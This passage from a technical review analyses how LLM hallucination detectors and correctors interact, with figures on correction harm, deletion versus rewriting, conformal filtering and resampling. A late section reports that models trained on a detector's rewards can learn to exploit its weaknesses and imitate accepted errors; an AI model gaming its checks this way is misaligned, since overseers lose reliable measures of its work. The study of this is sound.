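| --- | --- | --- |
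| The guideline contradicts the claim | 284 | 59 |
| The claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 75 |
| Another source supports the claim | 50 | 18 |
| The claim follows another version of the guideline | 37 | 8 |
| Total | 606 | 160 |

Masimov and colleagues count only the 284 contradicted claims as hallucinations, which gives a precision between 45% and 51%, depending on the retrieval method. The best method searched only the guideline section the question was written from, so it suits users who already know where the answer should be. Also counting claims that follow an outdated guideline, which are errors to a doctor who needs the current one, would raise overall precision from 47% to 53%.

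Recall is harder to measure. The researchers audited only flagged claims, so their list of 59 hallucinations omits any that every run missed. A single run flagged between 36% and 41% of the list on average, while three runs together flagged between 71% and 80%. The paper therefore recommends running the system three times where recall matters. But each run apparently began with a newly written answer, and some of those answers probably did not contain all 59 claims, so the figures do not show that checking the same answer three times would find twice as many errors.

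### Correct claims rewritten into errors

The researchers also recorded the outcome for each distinct claim. The next table compares outcomes for the 59 hallucinations with those for the 75 claims that agreed with the guideline.

| Outcome | Hallucinations | Correct claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct in the final answer | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Rewritten into an error | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
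| Still refuted after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 59 | 75 |

The success rate s is 38/59, or 0.64, and the harm rate h is 15/75, or 0.20. Break-even precision is therefore 0.20/(0.64 + 0.20), or 24%. Hallucinations made up 44% of these 134 claims, so acting on the flags corrected more errors (38) than it introduced (15).

The margin shrinks if weakening a correct claim also counts as harm. GPT-5.4 weakened 17 of the correct claims, which would raise h to 0.43 and break-even precision to 40%. It also weakened 11 of the 18 claims that another source supported. If all of these count as full errors, correction damaged 43 claims and fixed 38. That count is too strict, because a vague sentence usually does less harm than a false one. But a weaker claim can still change the advice, since the guidelines distinguish treatments they recommend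 from those a doctor should merely consider.

The rewriting instructions probably explain part of the damage. GPT-5.4 received a list of the refuted claims with GPT-4.1-mini's reasons, and was told to fix those problems and keep everything else. The instructions did not explicitly allow it to defend a claim, and it kept only 12 of the 75 correct ones unchanged, although it is a stronger model than GPT-4.1-mini. It did better as a judge when the researchers gave it the same passages and asked it to check the 606 flags. It did not refute 122 of the 235 claims that agreed with the guideline, though it also failed to refute 50 of the 284 hallucinations. Using it as a second check would have raised precision from 47% to 61%.

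The final answers contained 76 claims that GPT-4.1-mini still refuted. Of these, 27 were correct, and the other 49 were genuine errors:

- 26 were hallucinations that the system had failed to fix.
- 17 were errors that correction had introduced.
- 3 followed another version of the guideline.
- 3 were other new errors.

Correction itself therefore caused 35% of the genuine errors that the detector still flagged at the end.

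### Testing the tenfold reduction

Masimov and colleagues conclude that their system reduced hallucinated content roughly tenfold, from 284 hallucinations to 32 final answers with a genuine error. This compares a count of claims with a count of answers. Those 32 answers contained 49 errors, so counting claims both times gives a drop from 284 to 49, a reduction of 83%, or nearly sixfold.

Both numbers leave out errors that GPT-4.1-mini accepted. To estimate how common these were, the researchers drew 300 claims that it had judged supported and had GPT-5.4 check them again. GPT-5.4 disputed 11. The internist then reviewed all 11, along with 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the disputed claims were wrong, and so were two of the 89. Weighting the two groups by their size gives an error rate of

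(11/300 × 3/11) + (289/300 × 2/89) = 3.2%

The 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 6.7%. If the rate holds across all 14,274 accepted claims, 452 of them would be missed errors, with an interval from 95 to 963.

The units now match, because 284, 49 and 452 all count occurrences of claims across the 1,920 runs. If the rewriting left accepted claims alone, as the instructions intended, the missed errors belong in both the starting total and the final one:

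| Missed errors | Errors at the start | Errors at the end | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 284 | 49 | 83% |
| 95 | 379 | 144 | 62% |
| 452 | 736 | 501 | 32% |
| 963 | 1,247 | 1,012 | 19% |

The best estimate is a reduction of about a third. The range is wide because the projection depends on only five wrong claims. The projection may also cover claims that the detector marked unverifiable, which the paper elsewhere treats as accepted, although the internist reviewed only supported claims.

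A third may still be too high, because the 49 remaining errors are only those that GPT-4.1-mini continued to refute, and it may have accepted other bad rewrites. If the success and harm rates for distinct claims applied to all the flags, correction would have fixed about 183 of the 284 hallucinations and introduced about 47 errors, for a net gain of 136 out of 736, or 18%.

The missed errors were minor deviations rather than inventions. Two of the five gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. But most of the errors the detector caught were also minor deviations, since two-thirds of them were wrong numbers or misstated strengths of recommendation. The paper's figure of 1.7% for final answers with a genuine error is too low for the same reason. If each of the 452 missed errors fell in a different answer, about a quarter of the final answers would contain an error.

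### When most answers are right at the start

The cardiology system rewrites only refuted claims, which limits how much correct text it can damage. Other systems ask a model to reconsider every answer. This is equivalent to flagging everything, so precision equals the share of answers that are wrong at the start. If 75% of the answers are initially right, revision helps only when s is more than three times h, and at 95% s must be more than 19 times h. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this is a particular problem for reasoning models, which often start with high accuracy.

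In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) measured both rates on 500 arithmetic problems. A small open model answered each problem alone, then again after seeing another model's worked solution.

| Model solving the problem | Solution supplied by | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 83.8% → 67.4% |
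| Mistral | Llama 3.2 | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 34.6% → 85.2% |

Llama started with far more right answers to lose, and Mistral's solutions also led it to turn a larger share of them into wrong ones. Reitich recommends recording both how many answers were fixed and how many were spoiled, because the change in overall accuracy doesn't show how many right answers were lost. In an earlier study, GPT-4 got 191 of 200 maths problems right at first and 183 after revising its work. It could have spoiled eight answers and fixed none, or spoiled 17 and fixed all nine of the wrong ones.

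Newer models also change their own correct answers to wrong ones when they have no outside evidence. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to criticise and revise their answers about chemical compounds and materials. On one property, formation energy, the models fixed 35 wrong answers and spoiled 55 right ones. When a separate program checked their claims against a database and gave them the correct value for any claim it flagged, the models repaired 80% to 97% of the errors it caught, depending on the type of claim.

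But a reference value can also cause false alarms. In the same study, a simple database check flagged 116 values for the band gap, a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity, though 107 of them were correct. The models had given measured values, while the database held computed ones, which are typically 1 to 2 electronvolts lower. A corrector that relied on the database would have replaced these correct answers with less accurate ones. Polat and colleagues avoid this by accepting a value that matches either a measured or a computed reference.

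### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a claim

Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three correctors on the 916 RAGTruth responses their detector had flagged. A program split the responses into 7,926 claims, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model estimated the probability that the source supported each one. The 3,014 claims with a probability below 0.5 went to the corrector.

This claim checker ranked claims well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but at the chosen threshold it had a recall of 0.86 and a precision of only 0.40. The next table shows what deletion would do at three thresholds to the 6,921 claims that the researchers could match to the human annotations. The checker flags claims that score below the threshold, so a higher threshold flags more claims.

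| Threshold | Unsupported claims deleted (of 1,206) | Sound claims deleted (of 5,715) | Claims kept | Unsupported share of claims kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No deletion | 0 | 0 | 100% | 17.4% |
| 0.1 | 952 | 1,098 | 70% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 1,035 | 1,549 | 63% | 3.9% |
| 0.9 | 1,098 | 2,217 | 52% | 3.0% |

At a threshold of 0.5, deletion removes three sound claims for every two unsupported ones, so it does more good than harm only if losing a sound claim is less than about two-thirds as bad as keeping an unsupported one. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 is harder to justify because it deletes 83 more unsupported claims and 451 more sound ones. That is worthwhile only if losing a sound claim is less than 18% as bad as keeping an unsupported one.

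The response-level detector wrongly flagged 176 clean responses. The claim checker could have kept a response unchanged by classifying all its claims as supported, but the system edited 83.5% of the 176. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each edited response and left 75% of the text across all 176, while rewriting left 90%.

The same threshold sent half of the claims in question answering to the corrector and a third of those in summaries, because the Qwen model gave claims in answers lower probabilities of support. The median was 0.56 for question answering and 0.97 for summaries. A separate threshold for each task might therefore leave more correct text unchanged, but the researchers did not test this.

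The researchers compared the correctors by having three language models judge the repaired responses. Each judge labeled a response hallucinated if it found at least one unsupported passage.

| | Untouched | Deletion | Source substitution | Rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinated, Qwen judge | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Hallucinated, Llama judge | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
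| Hallucinated, Gemma judge | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |

Of the three repairs, deletion had the lowest hallucination rate and rewriting the highest under all three judges, although the difference between substitution and rewriting under the Llama judge could be due to chance. Deletion also kept the least text. Rewriting kept about 16 percentage points more than deletion, but its hallucination rate was 11 points higher under the Qwen judge, 5 under Llama and 3 under Gemma.

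The third corrector, rewriting, deleted more than half of the claims it received. A smaller Qwen model tried to rewrite all 3,014, but only 913 rewrites passed the final checks. The system replaced another 459 claims with a source sentence and deleted the remaining 1,642. A model that rewrote claims better could keep much more of the text.

A successful rewrite could keep useful text that deletion would remove. One response told the user to scroll to the "Default browser section", but the source called it the "Web browser section". Deletion removed the step from the instructions, while rewriting kept it and corrected the name. However, the text-kept figure is a count of characters, so it treats a bad substitution the same as a good one. An example is the complaint about a menu that replaced a remark on a restaurant's ambiance.

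The three judges produced the same ranking but very different effect sizes. Deletion lowered the hallucination rate by 39 points with Qwen as the judge, 26 with Llama and only 4 with Gemma. The Qwen judge is the same model that selected the claims for repair, so its scores may be biased towards the results of its own selections. All three judges were also very strict, labelling between 74% and 98% of the untouched clean responses as hallucinated.

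The Qwen judge flagged hallucinations in 54% of responses after deletion, but in 74% of the untouched responses that people had found clean. The other two judges also flagged the repaired responses less often, even though most of these had contained real hallucinations and deletion had missed some of them. A judge this strict has fewer passages to flag in a shorter response, so part of the apparent improvement probably came from having less text.

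### The perfect score of an empty answer

A program that deletes every claim leaves no hallucinations, so a lower hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much useful content the system kept.

A correction method can meet its factuality target by deleting every claim from most answers. Conformal factuality, for example, uses labelled examples to set a deletion threshold that should leave a chosen share of answers, such as 95%, with no unsupported claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied it to questions that may require several rounds of document search. With GPT-4o-mini on the HotpotQA dataset and a target of 95%, 97.2% of the answers were "fully supported" after deletion, but this figure counted empty answers as successes. Only 10.8% of the answers still contained any claims, and 78.5% of those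 were fully supported.

If n is the share of answers that are not empty and f is the share of those that are fully supported, the headline rate is

(1 − n) + nf

In this case it is roughly 0.89 + 0.08. Empty answers therefore supplied about 89 of the 97 percentage points.

With a looser target of 80%, 79.8% of the answers kept at least one claim, and 76.9% of those were fully supported. Moving to the 95% target emptied most of the answers and hardly improved the rest. This was one of the worst cases, and the result is imprecise because each test used 30 questions and the 95% target left only about three answers. With a Llama model on trivia questions, the same change raised the share of remaining answers that were fully supported from 78% to 94%, but the share of answers that were not empty fell from 81% to 51%.

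The tradeoff remained with a more recent model. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) let GPT-6 Luna decide when to search for more documents. On a set of real search queries, 65% of its answers were fully supported before deletion. After deletion at the 95% target, 89% of the non-empty answers were fully supported, but only 17% of the questions still had a non-empty answer.

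*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports three measures that can expose this kind of loss: the share of answers that are not empty, the share of true claims kept, and the share of answers with enough correct information to answer the question. The last is the most useful to a reader, because a response can keep nine of its ten true claims and lose the one that the user asked for. Calculating this share only for answers that were sufficient before filtering avoids counting answers that were already insufficient as damage from the filter.

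Correctors that keep most of the words need a similar check. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews a comparison of two editing systems, RARR and EFEC, given the same evidence for the same 150 passages. A score for how well sources support the text rose by 12.9 points with EFEC and 8.0 with RARR, so EFEC would look better on that score alone. But people judged that RARR had fully preserved the original intent in 90% of cases, against 16% for EFEC.

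Editing studies still often fail to measure how much correct text survives. In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) planted errors in texts and had several models correct them. Editing by OpenAI's o3 raised one factuality score from 34.4 to 92.6. Their main results do not show how much correct content was kept, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from precise corrections and how much from removing material.

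### Accuracy against the share of questions answered

The same problem arises when a system withholds whole answers. Researchers deal with it by reporting both coverage, which is the share of questions answered, and accuracy on those questions. Many papers replace accuracy with the error rate, which they call risk. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on the tradeoff between making errors and declining to decide.

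Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A confidence score then determines which answers to withhold.

| Answers given | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Accuracy on answered questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 70 | 30 | 100% | 70% |
| The 50 most confident | 44 | 6 | 50% | 88% |
| The 20 most confident | 19 | 1 | 20% | 95% |
| 50 chosen at random | 35 | 15 | 50% | 70% |
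| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | Undefined |

The first three rows are points on the curve produced by moving the confidence threshold. The random choice halves the number of wrong answers without improving accuracy, so a fall in wrong answers alone doesn't show that the system can identify which answers to withhold. A system that never answers has no wrong answers, but its error rate is undefined, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out.

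Two systems with different coverage are therefore hard to compare by a single score. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first answers only 0.05% wrong and about 5% right, while the second answers 8% wrong and 72% right. The second model might also be 99% accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

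The fair comparison is at matched coverage. The researcher adjusts one system's threshold until both answer the same share of questions, then compares their error rates. At that point, a lower error rate can come from better answers or from a better choice of which answers to withhold. If W is the number of wrong answers at the start, F the net number that the system corrects, B the number of wrong answers it withholds, and A the number of answers it gives, then

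Error rate = (W − F − B)/A

For the 50 most confident answers in the table, W is 30, F is 0 and B is 24, so the error rate is 6/50, or 12%.

Zhang and colleagues used this breakdown to examine TruthRL, which trains a model to abstain by rewarding correct answers, penalising wrong ones and scoring abstentions as zero. They compared it with the untrained model, set to abstain when semantic entropy, a measure of disagreement among repeated answers, passed a threshold. Across three models and three datasets, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined to answer were ones the untrained model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for the entropy threshold. The two methods were therefore about equally good at choosing when to abstain, and TruthRL's lower error rate came from better answers.

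The researchers then trained models only for accuracy and used a separate probe to decide which answers to withhold. At matched coverage, the error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's. This advantage was small and inconsistent, appearing in 17 of 27 comparisons. The practical benefit is that the operator can change coverage by moving the probe's threshold, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even after retraining with different rewards.

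Comparing deletion and rewriting when both keep the same share of claims would also help. Mulakkayala and colleagues tested them at one threshold, where deletion kept 62% of the claims and rewriting kept 79%. Rewriting had the higher hallucination rate, but deletion at a lower threshold would also have kept more claims and left more hallucinations. The published results do not show whether rewriting would still have the higher rate if both kept the same share of claims.

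## How far the detector limits the improvement

A corrector can repair only the errors that the detector passes to it. If the detector has a recall (R) of 0.7, the system can remove at most 70% of hallucinations. Correctors also fail on some of the errors they receive. With a success rate (s) of 0.6, the system removes R × s, or 42%, of hallucinations, and damage to correct text from false alarms lowers the net gain further.

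Because this ceiling is the product of R and s, the same increase raises it more when applied to the smaller factor. In this example, raising s by 0.1 would add 7 percentage points, while raising R by 0.1 would add 6.

The argument assumes that one detector checks the text once and that the remedy changes only the flagged claims. Many systems violate at least one of these assumptions.

### When a system can exceed the ceiling

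If the system makes repairs while the model is still writing, the rest of the text changes too. In Prasad and colleagues' Gemma system, R × s was about 0.33, but hallucinations fell by 58%, mainly because the repairs improved the text that followed.

Running a detector several times, or combining different detectors, can raise recall. If each run catches half of the hallucinations and the misses are independent, three runs catch 1 − 0.5³, or 88%. But some errors may escape every run. If 20% of the hallucinations do, and each run catches 62.5% of the others, recall per run is still 50%, but three runs catch only 76% and no number of runs can catch more than 80%. For example, Li, Dai and Li found that 12% of hallucinations were repeated in all ten sampled answers, and a detector that compares those answers would miss them on every run.

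Extra runs also add false alarms. If each run wrongly flags a random 5% of the sound claims, three runs together flag 14% of them. The extra runs are worthwhile only if the precision of the flags they add exceeds the break-even precision.

A remedy that acts on the whole answer can remove errors that the detector missed. If an answer contains five errors and the detector catches each one independently half of the time, it flags the answer 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). A corrector that edits only flagged claims could remove at most half of the errors, while withholding every flagged answer would remove 97% of them.

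In practice, misses within an answer often occur together. For example, if a search finds nothing about an obscure person, a detector that relies on it may miss every error about that person. The table shows the effect for answers with five errors.

| Chance of catching each error | Recall per error | Answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% in every answer | 50% | 97% |
| 90% in half of the answers, 10% in the rest | 50% | 70% |
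| 100% in half of the answers, 0% in the rest | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, withholding answers removes no more errors than perfect editing would. A benchmark that reports only recall per error would give all three detectors the same score.

Withholding an answer also removes whatever was right in it. A less drastic option is to choose among several complete answers, as Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues do for image captions in *HaloProbe* (2026). Their detector estimates the probability that each object named in a caption is in the image. While the model writes, the system keeps several candidate captions and favours those with better scores. They report that this reduced invented objects more than methods that alter the model's internal attention, and that the captions remained fluent. Switching to another caption can remove an invented object that the detector missed, although the new caption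 may contain a different one.

### Resampling until the detector accepts an answer

Another option is to discard each flagged answer and have the model write a new one until the detector raises no flag. Given enough attempts, the model will almost certainly produce a correct answer, but the detector may accept a wrong one first.

Let p be the chance that a sampled answer is right, and let R and the false-alarm rate f refer to whole answers. Each attempt has three possible outcomes:

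- The answer is right and the detector accepts it, with probability p(1 − f).
- The answer is wrong and the detector accepts it, with probability (1 − p)(1 − R).
- The detector flags the answer, and the model tries again.

The process ends only when the detector accepts an answer, so the final accuracy is

p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − R))

With p at 0.5, R at 0.8 and f at 0.2, the accuracy is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.10), or 80%. The process takes two attempts on average. Allowing more attempts does not raise the accuracy, because each attempt is four times as likely to produce an accepted right answer as an accepted wrong one.

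In terms of odds, resampling multiplies p/(1 − p) by (1 − f)/(1 − R), which is 4 in this example. The same detector therefore helps much less on hard questions:

| Chance that one answer is right | Accuracy after resampling |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |

Raising recall improves final accuracy more than reducing false alarms does here, because an error the detector accepts becomes the final answer, while a false alarm mostly just leads to another attempt. When p is 0.5, eliminating all false alarms would raise the final accuracy from 80% to only 83%, while raising recall from 0.8 to 0.9 would bring it to 89%.

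Resampling also cannot remove more than a share R of the wrong answers. Any wrong answer that the detector accepts on the first attempt remains, and later attempts can only add more. In the example, the share of wrong answers falls from 50% to 20%, a 60% reduction, although R is 80%. Regenerating whole answers can therefore exceed a ceiling based on recall per claim, but not one based on recall per answer.

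### A stricter threshold and more attempts

The 80% limit applies at one threshold. A stricter threshold accepts fewer answers, but a larger share of them are correct if the detector ranks answers well. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) work out what happens as the threshold becomes stricter and the number of attempts grows without bound.

Accuracy at strict thresholds depends on the answers that the detector scores as least suspicious. If a right answer is 20 times as likely as a wrong one to pass the strictest thresholds, accuracy approaches 20/21, or about 95%, when p is 0.5. If some right answers receive better scores than every wrong answer, accuracy can reach 100%. If the detector gives its best scores to right and wrong answers at similar rates, a stricter threshold hardly helps.

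The same limit applies when the model writes a fixed number of answers and the system picks the one with the best score. With only two answers, however, the improvement depends on AUROC, which covers all thresholds:

Gain in accuracy = p(1 − p)(2 × AUROC − 1)

If p is 0.5 and AUROC is 0.875, using the detector to choose between two answers raises accuracy from 50% to 69%. Detectors with the same AUROC give the same gain with two answers, but may reach very different limits with a hundred. Dorner and colleagues prove that it is generally impossible to tell from a few attempts whether accuracy will reach 100% or stay where it is.

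In an experiment on school maths problems, a small Qwen model wrote the answers and two larger Qwen models judged them. The choice of judge made no difference to accuracy when there were few attempts, but it made an increasing difference as the number of attempts grew. A trial with few attempts is therefore a poor way to choose a detector for a system that will resample many times.

### Harder questions produce more accepted errors

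Questions that still lack an accepted answer after several attempts are mostly hard ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this effect in programming. Their detector was a set of unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and check the output. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution also dropped the digits after the decimal point, but it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers. The researchers found such errors by running a much larger set of tests.

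For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they describe 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests catch 75% of wrong solutions and accept all right ones. These values give the following results:

| Attempt | Share of remaining tasks that are hard | Share of accepted solutions that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 42% | 84% |
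| 2 | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 97% | 42% |

By the third attempt, an accepted solution is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong solution does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should give up after two attempts, even if further attempts take no extra time or compute.

Stroebl and colleagues also tested this with real solutions from four Llama and Code Llama models. When the penalty for accepting a wrong solution was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for every model, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling. Newer models get far more of these tasks right at the first attempt, but a system that resamples still makes its later attempts on the hardest questions.

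### Giving the corrector reference flags

A disappointing gain may come from missed errors, poor repairs or both. To separate these causes, researchers can run the same corrector twice, first with the detector's flags and then with reference labels. The second run shows what the corrector could achieve with a perfect detector.

Suppose a detector catches 60% of the hallucinations and the corrector resolves 70% of those, which removes 42% of the total. It may be tempting to conclude that perfect detection would raise this to 70%. But if the corrector resolves only 58% of all hallucinations when it receives reference flags, its success rate on those the detector had missed is

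(0.58 − 0.42)/0.40 = 0.40

Perfect detection would then add 16 points instead of 28, and poor repairs would still leave 42% of the hallucinations in place. The earlier estimate for the Gemma system with perfect recall had to assume that missed errors were as easy to repair as caught ones. A run with reference flags directly measures how well the system repairs the missed errors.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. PaLM 2, a Google model, solved puzzles step by step, and the researchers obtained reference labels for the first wrong step in each solution. The system discarded that step and everything after it, then PaLM 2 wrote a different step and finished the solution. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with randomly chosen steps instead of the labelled ones.

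| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting words | 24% | 12% | 11% | 16% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 44% | 20% | 7% | 7% |
| Logical deduction | 37% | 22% | 11% | 13% |
| Arithmetic | 18% | 11% | 0% | 9% |
| Matching brackets | 18% | 5% | 7% | 16% |

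Giving the true location of the error helped in every task, but part of the improvement came from trying again, since random locations also fixed some answers. Trying again could also turn a right answer into a wrong one, even with the true location, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer.

Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. GPT-4, the best model they tested, correctly located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 53% of cases. But repair was also a serious limit, since PaLM 2 left between 56% and 82% of the wrong answers uncorrected even when given perfect locations. Their corrector was deliberately simple, so a better one might have fixed more answers using the same locations.

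Later work still separates finding errors from repairing them. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate mistakes in maths solutions even when they could read the reference solution. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) plants a known error in a model's reasoning and tests whether changing the role label attached to it prompts a correction. The paper presents this as only the repair half of a system, which would need a separate detector to find the error. Because all the planted statements are wrong, the experiment does not measure how often the model would spoil a correct statement after a false alarm. A complete test would also need to flag some correct statements.

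Researchers can also vary the detector's strength gradually. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) does this for programming problems, starting with a check that accepts every solution. Artificial checks then reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong solutions, and the strongest check uses all the available tests. If accuracy stays low even with the strongest check, the model rarely writes a correct solution, and better detection won't help much.

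### Revising answers from a knowledge graph

*KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) measured how much a detector's flags improved factual answers. The answers come from a knowledge graph, a network of entities and the relations between them. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", a search program retrieves the part of the graph around Australia, and Llama-4-Scout, an open model from Meta, should pick Canberra from it.

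KG-Guard is a small neural network that reads the question and the same part of the graph, then flags the chosen entities that are probably wrong. The system lists these for Llama, which answers again. The cycle ends when KG-Guard flags nothing, or after five rounds of revision.

The researchers tested the system on WebQSP (real search queries), CWQ (more complex questions) and PUGG (in Polish). An exact match must include every correct entity and no incorrect ones.

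| | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector recall | 81.3% | 90.2% | 93.5% |
| Detector precision | 84.9% | 85.8% | 78.1% |
| Exact match before revision | 42.8% | 51.1% | 45.3% |
| Exact match after revision | 60.4% | 68.8% | 62.3% |
| Answer F1 before revision | 59.5 | 57.2 | 53.1 |
| Answer F1 after revision | 72.5 | 71.7 | 67.2 |
| Questions with a right answer in the retrieved graph | 63.0% | 39.9% | 47.7% |

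The improvement was large and similar on all three datasets, and most of it came in the first round. The detector caught 81% to 94% of the wrong entities, but the share of questions without an exact match fell by only about a third. One reason is that an answer can also fail by omitting an entity, which leaves nothing to flag. Answer precision rose by 15.3 points on average and answer recall by 11.4, so revision was somewhat better at removing wrong entities than at finding missing ones.

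Retrieval also limits the improvement, because revision can't recover an answer that the search did not find, however good the detector is. Llama could pick only from the retrieved part of the graph, which contained a right answer for 39.9% of the CWQ questions. The exact-match score was 68.8%, so the scoring must have excluded many of the other questions or given credit for declining to answer them.

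Like resampling, the cycle ends as soon as KG-Guard accepts an answer, even if the answer is wrong. In many other cases, KG-Guard was still flagging something after five rounds. Sawczyn and colleagues do not report a run with reference flags, so we can't tell how many of the remaining failures came from the detector and how many from Llama's revisions.

### A detector that acts while the model writes

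Leon Beccard developed LettucePrevent in a master's thesis at Technische Universität Wien and described it in a July 2026 article on Hugging Face. As a model generates text, the system lowers the probability of tokens that its detector marks as unsupported. To save time, it can skip the check when the model assigns a very high probability to its next token.

The same detector had very different effects on three models that responded to 450 prompts from the RAGTruth test set:

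| Model | Hallucinated spans without the detector | Hallucinated spans with it | Change | Added running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B | 2,837 | 2,082 | −26.6% | 742% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,808 | 1,741 | −3.7% | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | 2,232 | 2,269 | +1.7% | 144% |

Only the Llama result is statistically significant. The article attributes the difference to tokenization, because the detector was trained on text split by one tokenizer and the other models split words differently. This is plausible, but the system also checked every step for Llama and skipped many high-confidence steps for Qwen and Mistral, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization. A second automatic detector counted the spans, and its errors may vary by model.

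The detector is also weak, with an F1 of 0.39. A much simpler detector, which rejects any number written in digits that does not appear in the source, worked better on a narrower problem. In a separate test on summaries, it reduced unsupported numbers in digits by 65% to 86% and added less than a second per summary. Some models wrote unsupported numbers as words instead, and counting these lowers the reduction to between 52% and 65%. The rule also blocks correct calculations, such as a percentage change that the source does not state, so it suits summaries that only copy figures but would do harm in a financial analysis.

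### Training a model on a detector's verdicts

A detector can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1 and a flagged answer earns 0, and a penalty discourages the model from departing too far from its original behaviour. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as this penalty approaches zero, the ideal trained model produces the same mix of answers as resampling.

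This happens because a wrong answer that the detector accepts gets the same reward as a right one. Training removes the flagged answers and leaves the others in their original proportions. In the earlier example, the trained model would be right 80% of the time on the first attempt. It would no longer need to resample, but its accuracy would have the same limit.

Running the same detector on the trained model's answers would then achieve nothing, because the only wrong answers left are those it accepts. Its recall on these answers would be zero, down from 0.8, although its score on an old benchmark would not change.

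Real training may fall short of this ideal. If wrong answers that pass the detector are easier to write than right ones, the model may learn to write more of them. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models can learn to exploit a detector's weaknesses instead of solving the task. They see a similar problem when developers use a detector to select fine-tuning examples. With the detector in the earlier example, one in five selected answers would be wrong, and the model would learn to imitate those errors.

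False alarms also affect what a model learns. If a detector often flags correct drug doses, the model can earn more reward by leaving doses out. The Gemma system had a related problem. Its training gave no reward for maintaining a true claim after a false alarm, and the trained model stopped doing so.

These effects are easy to overlook if the same detector provides the rewards and grades the result. Stroebl and colleagues used a larger set of tests to count the faulty programs that had passed the original tests. If they had graded the programs with only the original tests, they would have counted all of those faulty programs as successes.

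## Errors in the labels that measure the gain

Most claims in ordinary prose can't be checked against anything like the larger test set that Stroebl and colleagues used, so researchers rely on labels from people or models. These labels also contain mistakes, which can make a repair look better or worse than it is.

### Finding the errors that a detector missed

Precision is fairly easy to measure because annotators only have to check the flags. To measure recall, they also have to find the hallucinations that the detector missed, which could be anywhere in the unflagged text.

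Suppose a detector flags 200 of 2,000 claims. Reviewers check all 200 and find that 120 are hallucinated, so precision is 60%. They can't check all of the other 1,800 claims, so they check a random sample, drawn more heavily from claims that scored just below the threshold because missed errors are probably more common there.

| Unflagged claims | Number | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
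| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just below the threshold | 300 | 150 | 15 | 30 |
| Lower scores | 1,500 | 150 | 2 | 20 |

The detector missed an estimated 50 errors, which gives a recall of 120/170, or 71%. The reviewers have to scale up each group separately. If they pooled the sample instead, they would find 17 errors in 300 checks and estimate 102 missed errors and a recall of 54%.

The 95% interval for the number of missed errors runs from about 31 to 104, so recall could be from 54% to 79%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the second group, where the estimate of 20 errors depends on only two that the reviewers found. The blind expert review in the cardiology study had the same weakness, since its estimate depended on only five wrong claims.

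### Benchmarks with missing labels

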